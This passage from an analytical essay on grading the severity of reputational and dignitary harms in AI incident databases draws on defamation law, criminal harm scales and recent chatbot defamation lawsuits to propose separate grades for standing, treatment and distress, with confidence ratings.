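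Experiments since 2012 indicate that the victim's race sometimes lowers an award, but that the effect depends on the victim's sex, the defendant and how the researchers ask the question. This is a more limited conclusion than Bloom and Davies drew in 2012, when they wrote that the evidence of unfair compensation for women and minorities left "no room for argument". Most of the cases in these experiments also involved physical injuries, so they are only indirect evidence about humiliation or lost reputation.

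Where the victim lives can also affect the valuation. In an experiment on punitive damages, jurors who watched a summary of a lawsuit over environmental damage awarded more to local claimants. Where the company was based had no reliable effect, so the jurors seem to have favoured their neighbours without being harsher on outside companies. Editors of an international incident database could have a similar bias if they find it easier to imagine a humiliation in their own country than one abroad.

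Asking people for reasons may not remove these biases. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a study of mock jurors in a defamation case, reviews research showing that people often cannot report what influenced them, and that people who already prefer one side interpret new evidence to support it. A written justification can expose a factual mistake, as it did in *Blake v Fox*. But a grader who underestimates a victim's distress because of the victim's race will probably give some other reason and sincerely believe it.

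### Who reaches a court or a database

Data on court awards cover only people who sued. Cardi and colleagues describe a large American study from around 1980 in which black people were less likely than white people to turn a grievance over an injury into a claim, but more likely to do so over discrimination. Race did not significantly predict who succeeded in the injury disputes, so a researcher who looked only at outcomes would have missed the difference in who made claims. Claiming also varies with age. The US General Accounting Office found that patients on Medicare, which mainly covers older people, accounted for about 32% of hospital discharges between 1986 and 1990 but only about 10% of malpractice claims against hospitals.

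Part of the reason is financial. Many American lawyers take injury cases for a share of the award, so they need the likely award to cover the cost of the case. Finley reports that Californian parents whose children had died through malpractice struggled to find a lawyer because the cap left so little to recover. Chamallas and Wriggins describe a similar obstacle for victims of domestic violence. Liability insurance seldom covers deliberate wrongs, and many abusers could not pay an award themselves. A woman whose former partner makes a sexual deepfake of her may have the same problem, even if her evidence is strong.

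Differences in who sues can also distort later awards, because English judges compare libel cases with earlier awards, which went to people who could afford to sue or found someone to fund them. If few cleaners or care workers sue, judges will have few examples of how a false accusation affects someone whose next job depends on one employer's reference.

The AI Incident Database doesn't require anyone to sue, but it depends on public reports by third parties. Paeth and colleagues explain that journalists sometimes merge separate events into a larger story and leave out details that editors need to record each one. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own entry because it received enough reporting on its own, while other material from Russian influence campaigns is grouped into broader entries. Paeth and colleagues also note that even a low error rate in a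 popular chatbot could affect thousands of people, so many victims of false statements probably have no entry of their own.

Press coverage can affect the severity grade as well as which cases are included. Suppose a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a senator and another for a plumber. Reporters interview the senator, trace how far the claim spread and ask voters whether they believed it. The plumber gets one sentence in an article about chatbot errors. A grader may then give the plumber a low grade because the record contains no mention of distress or lost customers, even if he suffered more than the senator. The size of this bias is hard to estimate from a database alone, because victims whom nobody wrote about are missing from it.

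### Should the same wrong have the same value?

Some differences between awards are fair, because the same act can harm one person much more than another. A false accusation of child abuse may end a nursery teacher's career but have no effect on a retired engineer's friendships. The same award for both would be too little for the teacher or too much for the engineer. California's cap had this effect on the women in Finley's sample, since a woman whose jury valued her non-financial harm at $900,000 would receive $250,000 for it, the same as a woman whose jury valued it at $300,000.

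A victim's identity can also affect how much harm they suffer. Chamallas and Wriggins criticised the Texas court for paying too little attention to the victim's sex, because her sex affected what was likely to happen to her once the video circulated. A grader can consider harassment that followed a sexual fake, or the fact that a family disowned the woman in it, without assuming that all women suffer equally from such images or that men hardly suffer at all.

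These arguments work for standing and distress but are much weaker for treatment. If dignity means equal worth, a sexual fake of a cleaner is as degrading as the same fake of a film star, and it doesn't become less degrading because the victim is resilient or already has a bad reputation. This supports setting an equal minimum sum or grade for everyone subjected to the same degrading treatment. A court could then add money for distress and lost standing, while a grader would record them separately.

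An equal minimum would have protected the woman in the sterilisation case, since the number of children she had would not have affected how degrading the operation was. It would also cover people who never learn of the wrong, whom Mr Justice Mann was unwilling to leave without compensation in the Mirror case. The federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, which Chamallas and Wriggins use as an example, applied a similar idea to deaths. It presumed the same $250,000 in non-financial loss for each person who died, plus further sums for a spouse and dependants, while payments for lost earnings varied.

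The main objections to a minimum concern money. A fixed sum for every degrading act could overpay people for trivial insults and bankrupt a company whose system made the same mistake thousands of times. Courts might also start to treat the minimum as the normal award. These objections are weaker for a database, because a severity grade costs the defendant nothing directly. The grader still has to decide which insults are too minor to count as degrading.

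A grader can treat people as having equal worth and still consider what an act means. If a photo program labels a black man's portrait with the name of an ape, it repeats a racist insult long used to degrade black people. The same label on a white man's portrait might seem merely bizarre, so the black man's treatment is worse. If the program gave the white man an equally degrading label, his treatment should get the same grade.

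## Choosing what the grade should measure

Even a grader who treats all victims as equals has to decide what the grade should measure. It could measure how much distress a victim felt, how much esteem they lost, how degrading the treatment was, or how much the harm reduced their means of living an ordinary life. Each option has serious defenders, who would disagree about which incidents are worst.

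### Distress, esteem and dignity

The argument for measuring distress is that harm has to make somebody's life feel worse. Radin (1993), in *Compensation and Commensurability*, notes that American courts have traditionally awarded compensation for pain only if the victim was conscious of it. If the money is meant to console the victim, it is hard to justify paying someone in a permanent coma.

A victim's distress is hard for others to judge. *Harm*, by the criminologists Paoli and Greenfield, cites research showing that jurors and survey respondents greatly exaggerate how much a loss hurts because they underestimate how well people adapt. A grader who imagines being the victim could make the same mistake.

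A grade can instead measure lost esteem, which depends on other people's opinions of the victim. A statement can lower that esteem even if the victim doesn't find it insulting. *Reputation in a Networked World* (Ardia, 2010) describes an actor whose Wikipedia entry falsely says that he is in a gay relationship. He sees nothing wrong with being gay, but he worries that he will lose roles because of the entry.

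In a 1986 article, the legal scholar Robert Post distinguished reputation as property, as honour and as dignity. Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a surgeon operates drunk. If her reputation is property, she built it through years of good work, as a shop builds goodwill, and money can compensate her for lost patients. If it is honour, it comes with her position, and she needs public vindication more than money. If it is dignity, it is the respect that members of a community owe one another, and the false claim harms her by treating her as undeserving of it.

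Honour in this sense depends on rank, so it is a poor basis for a severity grade. The other two concepts, property and dignity, correspond roughly to standing and treatment. *Theories of reputation* (Oster, 2020) argues that only the property view can explain why courts protect the reputations of companies, which have no human dignity. The dignity view explains why an insult can be an offence in Germany even if only the victim hears it, whereas English defamation law requires that a third party receive the statement. It also explains why German courts protect the dead against the gravest attacks on their reputation.

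The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that dignity was once the high status of nobles and that modern law extends this status to everyone. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he describes dignity as a person's public standing as an equal member of society. People rely on this standing when they walk down the street or apply for a job, and a poster saying that their ethnic group does not belong in the town attacks it. Waldron thinks the law should protect this standing but should not protect people from feeling offended.

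His account explains why treatment can be degrading regardless of how the victim feels about it. It works less well for a fake sexual image that stays on its maker's computer, because the image hasn't changed the public status of the woman it depicts. The philosopher Immanuel Kant's view of dignity covers that case better. Kant held that nobody should treat a human being merely as a means to an end, and the maker has treated the woman that way whether or not anyone else sees the image. A grade for treatment can use both ideas by rating degrading treatment as more severe when it is public.

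### The effect on an ordinary life

The fourth option comes from criminal law. Judges who want sentences to reflect the seriousness of crimes have to compare wrongs such as burglary and assault, which affect different interests. In 1991 the legal scholars Andrew von Hirsch and Nils Jareborg proposed comparing them by their effect on the victim's living standard. They defined living standard broadly, as the economic and other means that ordinarily help a person live a good life.

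In the method set out in *Criminalisation* (Burton, 2007), the grader first identifies which of four interests the crime affects: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, or privacy and autonomy. For each affected interest, the grader estimates how far a typical case would reduce a typical victim's living standard, then converts that estimate into a grade of harm.

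| Living standard affected | What it provides | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Subsistence | Survival with basic human capacities | Grave |
| Minimal well-being | Minimal comfort and dignity | Serious |
| Adequate well-being | Adequate comfort and dignity | Upper-intermediate |
| Enhanced well-being | A quality of life well above adequate | Lower-intermediate |
| Little or no effect | | Lesser |

The grade also depends on the period it covers. Von Hirsch and Jareborg would ask the victim "How has your year been?", because nearly every crime would look terrible over a day and most would look trivial over a decade. They chose only four levels of living standard because a hundred levels would make the scale seem more precise than it was.

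They rated the humiliation of rape as an attack on minimal well-being, which makes it serious harm. They rated the loss of privacy in a burglary the same way if the burglar ransacked the home, but two levels lower if the burglar left it largely undisturbed. Humiliation can never count as grave harm on this scale, because they thought a person could survive it.

Burton applied the method to four cases of photography without consent: a child playing in a park, a topless bather on a public beach, a woman filmed up her skirt in a shopping centre, and a housemate in the shower. All four fell at the mildest of the four living-standard levels. Burton had expected the last two to be worse. Photographing the housemate was a crime in all four legal systems the article compared. Putting the pictures online might raise the rating by a level or two, but Burton thought a lower rating more appropriate over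 a whole year.

These results are partly due to Burton reasoning from the examples in the original article instead of asking victims about their year. Someone who had to move out because a housemate filmed them in the shower might well say that it ruined the year. But a scale that also has to cover murder and armed robbery has little room to distinguish between such cases. Incident databases have the same problem when they grade humiliation on a scale whose upper levels are only for deaths.

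Paoli and Greenfield report deeper objections that the analysis lacks an underlying moral theory and a clear way to handle probability. Burton concedes that the list of interests is incomplete and rests on the impressions of von Hirsch and Jareborg. The list includes humiliation but not reputation, so it has no obvious place for the harm to the surgeon whom an AI summary confused with a less competent namesake.

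### From living standards to a harm assessment

*Framework to Assess the Harms of Crimes* (Greenfield and Paoli, 2013) presents a procedure for assessing whole criminal activities, such as drug trafficking. An analyst lists the possible harms and their victims, which can be individuals, institutions or the environment. The analyst then rates how severe each harm is and how often it occurs, and combines the two ratings to set priorities. When Greenfield and Paoli applied the procedure to cocaine trafficking in Belgium, they concluded that the trafficking did less harm than people routinely assumed.

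The later list's main types of harm are damage to functional integrity, material interests, reputation and privacy. Reputation replaces freedom from humiliation, which was in the earlier list. This makes sense if the victims include companies, since a company can lose its reputation but can't be humiliated. But a person can be humiliated without losing their reputation, like the nurse whose colleagues side with her over a fake nude image.

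*Assessing the Harms of Crime*, a later book by Greenfield and Paoli, separates harms that result directly from an activity from more remote ones. The same distinction matters for AI incidents. If a chatbot falsely calls a coach a child abuser and a stranger who reads this attacks him, the injury depends on the stranger's decision as well as the chatbot's error. The incident record should include the attack, but the injury should not raise the grade for lost standing.

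Paoli and Greenfield also explain that most assessments use a typical victim because nobody can follow every victim of a crime for years, and because people differ greatly in how much the same crime hurts them. An evaluator testing a chatbot before release must use a typical victim because there is no actual one yet. But an editor recording an incident often knows something about the person harmed, and assuming a typical victim can then be misleading.

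### Three difficult cases

Each of the four measures gives a strange answer in at least one of these invented cases.

| Case | Distress | Lost esteem | Degrading treatment | Effect on ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man makes a sexual fake of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop; she never finds out | None | None | Grave | None |
| A chatbot says that a school caretaker murdered his wife, who works in the school office; nobody believes it | Perhaps some | None | Some | None, but serious in a typical case |
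| A photo app captions a student's portrait "scruffy"; he is too upset to leave home for months | Grave | None | Slight at most | Grave, but slight in a typical case |

A grader who measured only distress would record no harm to the woman in the fake until she learned of it. Some philosophers would accept this and say that the man wronged her without harming her. That position is consistent, but it awkwardly implies that if a friend tells her about the image, the harm becomes grave and the friend seems to have caused most of it. It is more natural to say that the man had already done something terrible to her and that the friend's news added distress.

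Lost esteem is zero in all three cases, provided no parent keeps a child away from the caretaker as a precaution. A typical false accusation of murder would do far more damage. The evaluator who finds this failure in testing should treat it as serious, because the next person the chatbot accuses may not have a living wife nearby to prove the accusation false.

The student's case is the hardest to grade by treatment alone. His suffering is real, and a grade of "slight" would leave it out. But if the grade depended only on his suffering, the caption would get the same grade as a sexual fake that caused the same distress. In an essay on data protection claims, Transformative Private Law describes one solution, which is to ask what a reasonable person would experience in the circumstances and ignore what the claimant felt. This suits a court that wants consistent awards. A database can do better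 by giving the student a high grade for distress and a low one for treatment, so that readers can see both that the caption was mild and that it affected him terribly.

### Gravity, numbers and repair

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) set a broader test, under which companies should judge the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and irremediable character. Scale is how grave the impact is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediability is how far it is impossible to return them to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

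An impact can be severe on one of these grounds alone. This is an advantage for dignitary harm, because a company can't dismiss a sexual deepfake just because it affected only one woman. The fake is grave, and nobody can retrieve every copy once strangers have downloaded it. A false accusation may be just as grave but easier to repair, if the few people who read it also read a correction the next day.

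Scope is easy to misapply to reputational harm because "people affected" could mean the victims or the audience. If 10,000 people read that one coach is an abuser, the accusation has one victim, and the size of the audience affects how much standing he lost. If a chatbot makes the same accusation against 10,000 coaches, each to a different person, there are 10,000 possible victims, each of whom may have lost little. It is clearer to grade the harm to each victim, using audience size as evidence of lost standing, and to record the number of victims separately.

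The UN test does not specify what makes an impact grave. A company has to decide whether "scale" refers to the victim's feelings, their reputation or the way someone treated them. The UN also intends severity to be relative to the other impacts the company has identified. This helps a company decide what to deal with first, but two companies could use "severe" for very different harms, so a database can't compare their judgements directly.

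### Whether these harms can be ranked at all

Radin raises a more basic objection to all such scales. Many lawyers and economists assume that every value can be converted into a common unit, usually money. Radin calls this the reductionist claim and doubts it. She also doubts the separate scalar claim, that all values can be ranked from least to most valuable.

One of Radin's examples is a man who can earn $100,000 more by taking a job in a distant city, where he will have to live without his wife. An economist may infer from his choice that her company is worth less than $100,000 to him. Radin thinks this does not follow, because people do not usually understand such a decision as a trade. She quotes a standard statement of American tort law on humiliation and pain: "a sum of money is not the equivalent of peace of mind".

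Harms can be ranked without giving each one a numerical value. Most people would agree that a false accusation of child abuse is worse than a false accusation of parking illegally, and they don't need to know how much worse. Von Hirsch makes a similar distinction about punishment in *Proportionality, Censure, and the Principles of Sentencing*. We can be confident that robbery deserves a heavier sentence than petty theft without knowing whether a robber deserves two years or three.

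This answers the reductionist claim but not Radin's doubts about the scalar claim. She criticises a nine-point scale that American insurance regulators used for medical injuries, even though it contains no prices. Death is at the top and "emotional only" is at the bottom, one level below minor cuts and rashes. Even the researchers who wanted to use the scale to set damages admitted that some emotional injuries are worse than a cut. Such a scale ranks years of humiliation below a rash because the humiliation causes no physical injury.

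The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that two things usually have to be compared in some particular respect. Two careers may be impossible to rank overall, even though one clearly pays better. Similarly, graders can often rank two incidents by how much esteem the victims lost, even if they can't say which incident was worse overall.

The small-improvement argument from philosophy makes the difficulty with overall rankings clearer. Suppose ten colleagues have seen a fake nude image of a nurse and all support her, while a plumber has lost half his customers because a chatbot called him a fraud. Many people would say that neither case is worse. If the cases were exactly equal, an eleventh viewer would make the nurse's case worse than the plumber's. That seems wrong, because one more viewer hardly matters to the comparison. So the cases are not equal either.

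Philosophers disagree about what this means. John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness in words like "better", while Ruth Chang argues that the two things are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Others think that one case really is worse and we don't know which. A grader does not have to settle the question, because all three views give a reason to distrust a single overall score that puts the nurse above the plumber.

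Broad levels help only partly. If both cases get a 3 on an overall scale from 1 to 4, that need only mean they are roughly equally bad. But if the nurse's case keeps gaining viewers, it has to move to 4 at some point. Anyone reading the grades would then think that one extra viewer had made her case worse than the plumber's.

Separate grades avoid most of these comparisons, but some remain. A woman who loses her sister's trust and a man who loses the respect of everyone in his profession have both lost standing, and it isn't obvious who lost more. The reply to Radin therefore works well when cases differ greatly in the same respect, and less well when they differ in kind or fall near the boundary between two levels.

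Radin also worries that an official scale could change how people think. If insurers and courts keep treating emotional injury as the mildest kind, the public may come to agree. She admits she doesn't know how to test this. The possibility is still a reason not to rate humiliation and broken bones on one scale unless somebody has to choose between them.

### Three grades and what they cost

The best design gives each victim separate grades for standing, treatment and distress. The effect on the victim's ordinary life is useful evidence for standing and distress. If friends stop visiting, that suggests lost standing, and if the victim stops sleeping or working, that suggests distress. The effect on ordinary life should not have its own grade, because that grade would count the same losses again and would also include lost income.

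One year, the period von Hirsch and Jareborg use, is a sensible default for grading standing and distress, with a note if the harm is likely to last longer. Treatment doesn't need a period, because a quick recovery doesn't make what someone did to the victim any less degrading.

Microsoft's *Harms modeling*, a template for people designing technology, lists "dignity loss" separately from "emotional or psychological distress". Its sample table rates the potential for distress as high and the potential for dignity loss as moderate, a difference that a single rating would hide. The template also includes probability and frequency, which relate to risk rather than severity.

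A scale used by the British data protection regulator shows why it matters to separate distress from standing. The ICO (2025) grades harm by its impact on the person affected. One of its examples of moderate harm is an employee whose vetting check included incorrect information about their criminal history. The organisation corrected the record within a month, but the employee experienced a lot of stress and worry about their reputation. That worry is a form of distress, but the example does not establish whether the employer thought less of the employee, so it can't support a grade for standing.

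Blame should be recorded separately from harm, in its own field. Von Hirsch treats the seriousness of a crime as a combination of harm and culpability, which is right for deciding a sentence but would make a harm grade impossible to interpret. The blame field could use criminal law's distinctions between intentional, reckless and negligent conduct. A company that ignored fifty complaints about false accusations would then be rated more blameworthy than one that had no warning, even if the harm to their victims received the same grade.

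This design takes more work, and many grades will be missing. A news story may describe an image in detail without mentioning how its subject felt or what her colleagues thought, so the grader can assess only her treatment. The three grades also overlap in practice. Public humiliation often lowers someone's standing and causes distress, so three high grades do not mean that the person suffered three unrelated injuries.

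A regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer can follow the UN approach and treat an incident as serious if any one grade is high enough. That rule favours well-documented victims, since a missing grade can never cross the threshold. Adding the three grades would be worse, because that treats one level of lost standing as equal to one level of distress. An editor who wants a single list of the worst incidents has to decide how much weight to give each grade, and should publish the weights, because another editor could choose different ones and get a different list from the same grades.

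## Finding evidence of harm in an incident record

A grader often has only a few news reports on which to base the three grades. Treatment is the easiest to grade, because the image or text is most of the evidence. Standing is much harder, because it depends on the opinions of people reporters rarely interview. English libel judges often lack evidence of those opinions too, so they infer lost standing from facts that are easier to prove.

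### How English judges infer lost esteem

Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must show that a statement caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to do so. The UK Supreme Court's *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd and another* (2019) settled what counts as proof. In 2014 British newspapers published articles about Bruno Lachaux, a French engineer living in the United Arab Emirates. A judge found that they meant, among other things, that he had been violent towards his wife and had falsely accused her of abducting their son. The publishers argued that he had not shown serious harm.

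The Court of Appeal thought it enough that the words tended to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court held that judges must also look at the words' actual effect. Lord Sumption, who wrote the judgment, gave the example of a grave allegation that reaches only a few people, or people who do not believe it. Those facts can now defeat the claim. Before the Act, they could reduce the damages, but the statement still counted as defamatory.

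Lachaux won without evidence from readers about how the articles had affected their opinion of him. The trial judge relied on the size of the readership and the gravity of the allegations. He also found that at least one identifiable person in Britain who knew Lachaux had seen the articles, and that others who knew him, or would come to know him, had probably seen them too. Lord Sumption accepted this reasoning because on such questions "precision will rarely be possible".

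A rule requiring witnesses would also produce misleading evidence. People who believe a false accusation tend to avoid the accused, so they are unlikely to testify for them. The readers most willing to testify are friends who never believed the accusation.

Inference still has to start from established facts. In Lachaux's case, the two sides had agreed on readership figures. The trial judge in *Blake v Fox* said that "drawing inferences is not a process of speculative guesswork", and the Court of Appeal quoted the passage. In *Jameel v Dow Jones* (2005), a Saudi claimant sued over an online article that accused him of funding terrorism. Only five people in England and Wales had seen it, and the court stopped the claim because so little was at stake.

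A grader can use the same method with two changes. First, the grader should take into account similar allegations that other people have published. English judges ignore these when they assess the harm from a statement, partly because they often cannot tell which version a reader saw first. But if ten newspapers had already called a man a fraud, a chatbot that repeated the claim may have changed few minds. Second, a grade inferred from a statement's gravity and reach may have to be a range. The judges in *Lachaux* had to decide only whether the harm was serious, and gravity and reach may show that without showing which level of a scale fits.

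### A checklist for the grader

The grader should work through these questions in order.

1. How grave is the imputation or image? This limits how much esteem the person could lose, and it is the main evidence for the treatment grade. The grader should copy the exact words, because "is facing a lawsuit" and "lost a lawsuit" tell readers different things.
2. Can people tell whom it concerns? Nobody loses standing if no reader can identify them, although a sexual image can degrade a person whom viewers don't recognise. A name is not essential, since a job and a small town may be enough.
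3. How many people saw it, and did they know the person? One employer who believes an accusation can matter more than a thousand strangers. The grader should include people who were about to meet or hire the person.
4. How credible did the source look? Readers who disbelieve an accusation usually think no less of its subject, though some may keep away as a precaution.
5. How long did it stay up? A longer period usually means more readers, and it can prolong distress. If the grader already has a reliable count of readers, the extra time should not raise the estimate of the audience again.
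6. Did a correction reach the same audience? A correction can repair standing only among people who see it.
7. What consequences do we know of? They can be evidence of lost standing or of distress, but the grader needs some reason to think that the output caused them.

The question about known consequences comes last because many records contain none and a dramatic loss could influence the answers to the other questions. For example, a grader who first reads that a business was ruined may assume that the audience was large.

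The answers are evidence for a judgement, and adding them up as points would be misleading. For example, a grave accusation that nobody believed would get a middling total even though it hardly damaged the person's reputation.

### Applying it to four lawsuits

The four cases below have reached different stages in court, and the grader has to separate what a judge found from what one side alleges.

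*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes *Walters v OpenAI*. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT wrongly said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has made claims against Google that are still allegations. In the complaint attached to its *Summons* (2025), the company alleges that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, displayed the false claim that the state's attorney general was suing it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a federal judge found in January 2026 that Google had tried too late to move the case out of state court. The judge sent it back,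 according to Mealey's *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026). That ruling decided only which court would hear the case.

The activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's chatbot Bard falsely called him a child rapist, among other things. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his claim, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge normally assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the refusal is not evidence that they are.

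A publishing house and its subsidiary objected to statements in Google's AI Overviews that they ran subscription scams. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court granted most of the interim injunction they sought and held Google directly responsible for the text (LG München I, 2026). Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

| | Walters | Wolf River | Starbuck | Munich publishers |
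|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Embezzlement | Deceptive sales, leading to a state lawsuit | Child rape and other crimes | Subscription scams |
| Identifiable? | Yes, by name | Yes, by name | Yes, by name | Yes, by name |
| Audience | One journalist | Some customers (alleged); total unknown | Not established | Unknown beyond those who collected the evidence |
| Credibility | Reader doubted it | Text cited four web pages (alleged) | Not established | Readers had no reason to check, the court held |
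| Time | Reader knew it was false within 90 minutes | September 2024 to at least March 2025 (alleged) | Not established | At least 20 January to 10 February 2026 |
| Correction | Reader discovered the error | Not established | Not established | Later overviews differed; effect on earlier readers unknown |
| Consequences | No actual damages, Walters conceded | Cancelled contracts (alleged) | Not established | Unknown |

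Only the harm to Walters's standing can be graded with confidence, and it belongs at the lowest level. The journalist, Riehl, sat on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that Walters failed to show that Riehl had believed the answer. The court also found no negligence by OpenAI, a finding that belongs in the separate field for blame.

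The Georgia judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The Munich judges were less persuaded by Google's similar argument that users knew not to trust AI answers blindly and could check the linked pages. They replied that the overview was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to check, and that it would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI* cites 2025 Pew research that found Google users were much less likely to click on a source shown in an AI Overview.

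These views can be reconciled. Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, and his doubts are better evidence of disbelief than the warning. A parent who asks about a sports coach may see the same warning and still decide not to risk trusting the coach. The grader should therefore look for signs of what readers believed, and treat a general disclaimer as weak evidence of disbelief.

Wolf River's allegations include the most direct evidence of lost standing. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that, according to the complaint, former customers told the company they had backed out after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales. If those customers testify to this, their testimony would be evidence that they read the claim, believed it and acted on it. It would still matter whether they had also read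 genuine complaints about the company, since one of the overviews mentioned poor reviews as well as the lawsuit.

Wolf River also claims a loss of $24.7 million for 2024. English law uses serious financial loss to decide whether a business has suffered serious harm to its reputation, but a grader should record the sum separately. Because Wolf River is a company, it can be graded only for standing.

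Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, and part of his evidence is that, he says, the chatbot he is suing over told him so. The judge declined to rule the theory out before the two sides had exchanged evidence. A grader should give the chatbot's statement almost no weight, because a chatbot that makes up crimes can also make up an explanation of its own programming.

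Even the Munich findings need some care, because they depended partly on which side had the burden of proof. The court treated the serious factual claims as untrue partly because German law required Google to show that they were true, and Google had not. The publishers also objected to a statement that they worked with a particular debt-collection company, but the court thought this much less damaging, so the publishers had to show that it was false. They did not, and the court refused to ban it. The grader should mark that statement as unproven either way.

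### When nobody knows who saw the answer

A newspaper can report how many copies it printed, but a chatbot usually gives its answer to one person in private, so the victim may never hear of it. The victim also cannot find the same answer by searching the web, as they could with a defamatory article.

Different people may also get different answers. Wolf River quotes one overview that described the attorney general's lawsuit as current, another that dated it to 2022, and a third that listed the company among solar lenders. A search for the exact wording of the first would miss the others, even though all three would put off a customer. The grader should treat such answers as versions of one imputation and keep the wording of each.

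A false answer can return after it seems to be gone. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that James Keene, a writer and former FBI operative, alleges that Google falsely told users in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, then privately apologised after he complained. He also alleges that an AI Overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026, and that another called him a former drug "kingpin" that September. These are allegations, though a judge has let part of the case proceed.

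Keene alleges in his complaint that the statements were accessible to tens of millions of users a day. That is how many people use Google, and most of them have never looked him up. He also names people who, he says, saw the same or similar results. This is more useful to the grader, especially if those people might have hired him.

The audience for a chatbot's answer may be small but important. Many newspaper readers have never heard of the person in a story and will never meet them, while someone who asks a chatbot about a plumber may be about to hire that plumber. An error shown to ten people who asked about the plumber could do more harm than one shown to a large audience in another country, but some of the ten may be the plumber's friends checking whether the error is still there.

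Even when an error is corrected quickly, it may be unclear who saw it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a newspaper illustrator who drew a picture for a story about a three-year-old girl who disappeared in 1970. Google's AI summaries wrongly identified the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google soon corrected the error, but the correction doesn't show whether a client or neighbour had already seen it.

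### What logs and repeated prompts can show

The company that runs a chatbot may have logs of its conversations. These could show how many users received a false accusation about a person, when they received it and how they phrased the question. An investigator would have to search by the person's name and the meaning of the accusation, since its wording varies.

Logs don't show what the reader believed, and they may not show whether the reader knew the victim or what the reader later told other people. Logs can also be lost, and most victims and database editors can't get them without the company's help or a court order. Social media data can be lost too, as the Court of Appeal noted in *Blake v Fox*, because deleting a tweet makes its viewing figures unavailable.

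Google's search suggestions are a weak substitute. Typing Wolf River's name allegedly brought up "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Google says these suggestions reflect real searches, so some people had probably looked for a lawsuit. But the suggestion doesn't show how many, and some may have been Wolf River employees.

Anyone with access to the system can ask it the same question again. The Munich publishers relied on overviews from 20 and 26 January, and on a similar one from 10 February, after their lawyers had written to Google. The court accepted emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a full results page as evidence that Google had displayed the overviews. A grader should look for similar material, including the full question, because a leading question can prompt a chatbot to make an accusation. The Munich searches paired the publisher's name with the German word for "scam",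 though Google's own suggestions had included it.

Testers can estimate how often the system gives a false answer now by prompting it repeatedly. If a tester asks about a teacher 100 times and gets no false accusation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If 2,000 people had asked the same question, as many as 60 could have received a false accusation. This calculation assumes that the tester's questions resemble those people's questions and that the system has not changed since they asked.

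Without logs, a tester usually doesn't know how many people asked the question, so repeated prompting is little help in estimating how many saw the answer. Failing to reproduce an answer also doesn't prove that it won't appear again. The Munich court accepted that the original overviews no longer appeared, but granted the injunction partly because nobody could safely rule out their return.

### Rules for missing evidence

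The record should have separate entries for "negligible" and "unknown", unlike the MIT AI Incident Tracker, whose lowest grade can mean either. "Negligible" means there is evidence of little or no harm, as there is for Walters's standing. "Unknown" means there isn't enough evidence to tell how much harm there was, as with the illustrator's loss of standing.

The grader should apply this rule to each component. If the reports describe a sexual deepfake of a woman but not how she felt, the grader should grade her treatment and record her distress as unknown. The grader can infer that a victim lost standing if the accusation against them is grave and the record makes it likely that someone who knew them, or might deal with them, took it seriously.

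Each grade also needs a confidence rating.

| Confidence | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| High | A court's finding after hearing both sides, an admission, or reliable records |
| Medium | Independent reports that agree, or an inference from well-established facts |
| Low | One side's allegations, or a single unchecked report |

These confidence levels are starting points. A finding made at an interim hearing, or because the defendant offered no defence, may deserve only medium confidence, and an allegation with the original emails attached may deserve more than low confidence.

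Low confidence in the evidence should not lower the severity grade. If the only evidence that a man lost nearly all his friends is his own account, the grader should record a grave loss with low confidence. Recording a moderate loss instead would confuse how bad the harm was with how well it was documented. It would also further disadvantage victims whom reporters ignored.

An editor who adds up the grades should publish the number of unknowns alongside any percentage, because the percentage depends on how the unknowns are counted. Suppose a database has 100 incidents, of which 15 have a grave loss of standing, 45 have a lesser one and 40 are unknown. If the editor counts every unknown as negligible, 15% of incidents are grave. If all the unknowns turned out to be grave, the figure would be 55%. Leaving them out gives 25%, which is right only if the undocumented cases resemble the documented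 ones.

Every grade should carry a date and a list of the evidence behind it, so that an editor can revise it when new facts arrive. Testimony from Wolf River's former customers could raise confidence in that case's grade, or show that they had cancelled for another reason. If an appeal court in the Munich case accepted the facts but decided that Google was not liable, the severity grade should stay the same. When a grade changes, the editor should keep the old one in the record with the reason for the change, so that anyone studying trends can tell whether it came from new evidence or a new grading standard.

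## Writing the severity levels and choosing reference cases

After organizing the evidence, a grader should rate the harm's severity on a scale with a fixed top and bottom, because people who agree about how bad a wrong was can still give very different numbers when the scale has no limits. A fixed top also has a drawback, which a survey about online content illustrates.

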